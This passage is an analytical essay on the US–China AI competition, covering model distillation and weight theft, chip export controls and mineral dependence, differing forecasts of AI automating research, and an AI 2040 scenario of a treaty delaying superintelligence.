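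Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the belief that the first to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage. The model supports this doubt if copying remains easy. Much less US progress would reach China if American labs kept their best systems for internal research, because outsiders could no longer distil them. Chinese labs would then have to rely on published ideas, their own discoveries or theft.

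Theft could erase much of the US lead at once. Lifland and colleagues think that if a superhuman AI researcher were developed soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. Christiano wants labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. China would still need chips to run a stolen model, though. With one-eighth of the compute, it could run about one-eighth as many copies, so the United States could start to pull ahead again unless China stole the next model too.

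### What fast and slow progress would mean for the 2030s

If AI automates its own development in 2027 or 2028, it will do so while chip controls are near their strongest. Huawei would be making perhaps 2% as much computing power as Nvidia, and Chinese factories would still lack EUV machines. Both governments would probably restrict access to their countries' best models. Washington's suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 is a small precedent. Fast progress therefore makes it more likely that the US and China will rely on separate models, even though American companies widely use Chinese models today.

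The United States would still depend on Chinese minerals, because it could not open new mines immediately, even with better AI. Beijing could therefore threaten the supply of magnets and refined metals during the years when American labs most wanted new hardware.

AI could also help China replace foreign chipmaking machines sooner. Suppose a lithography programme needs six years of design followed by four years of construction and testing. If AI makes the design work three times faster and changes nothing else, the programme takes six years instead of ten. So even if the US had an early lead in AI, China could stop depending on foreign machines sooner, provided its engineers had models good enough to help.

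Erdil expects a later transformation than Kokotajlo does, but he doesn't rule out an early one. If his two events are close enough to compare, he gives about a 20% chance before 2029, a 30% chance from then until 2040 and a 50% chance later. Kokotajlo gives a more than 50% chance before 2029. Patel reports that the two men don't consider this a huge difference, since a serious plan is needed under either forecast.

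Kokotajlo and Erdil's disagreement about timing could still change a decision about export controls. Suppose strict controls benefit the United States by 10 units if AI soon automates research, but otherwise harm it by 4 units because they build up Chinese suppliers. The controls then benefit the United States on average if the chance of early automation is above 4 / (10 + 4), or 29%. With these values, Kokotajlo would support the controls and Erdil would not, even if they disagreed only about timing. The calculation leaves out the risk that controls make a treaty with China harder to negotiate. Both think the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require such a treaty.

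On Erdil's median timeline, most of the 2030s would pass before full automation. By 2035, China might make a tenth as much computing power as Nvidia, and new mines would be reducing American dependence on Chinese minerals at about the same time. Each government would therefore lose leverage over the other, and how widely ordinary companies used AI would matter more than a lead of a few months. The two countries' AI could remain partly divergent through much of the decade, with hardware decoupling becoming feasible towards its end.

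In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual authors give it a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would fail or weaken badly within ten years. Together, these figures imply a 2–8% chance of a deal that lasts a decade. Friedman objects that the scenario simply assumes the political change it would need.

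Such a deal would link the two ecosystems without restoring trade in chips. Each country would have to let the other verify its large data centres. The plan also suggests putting new US data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, so that each side could destroy the other's without bloodshed if the agreement collapsed.
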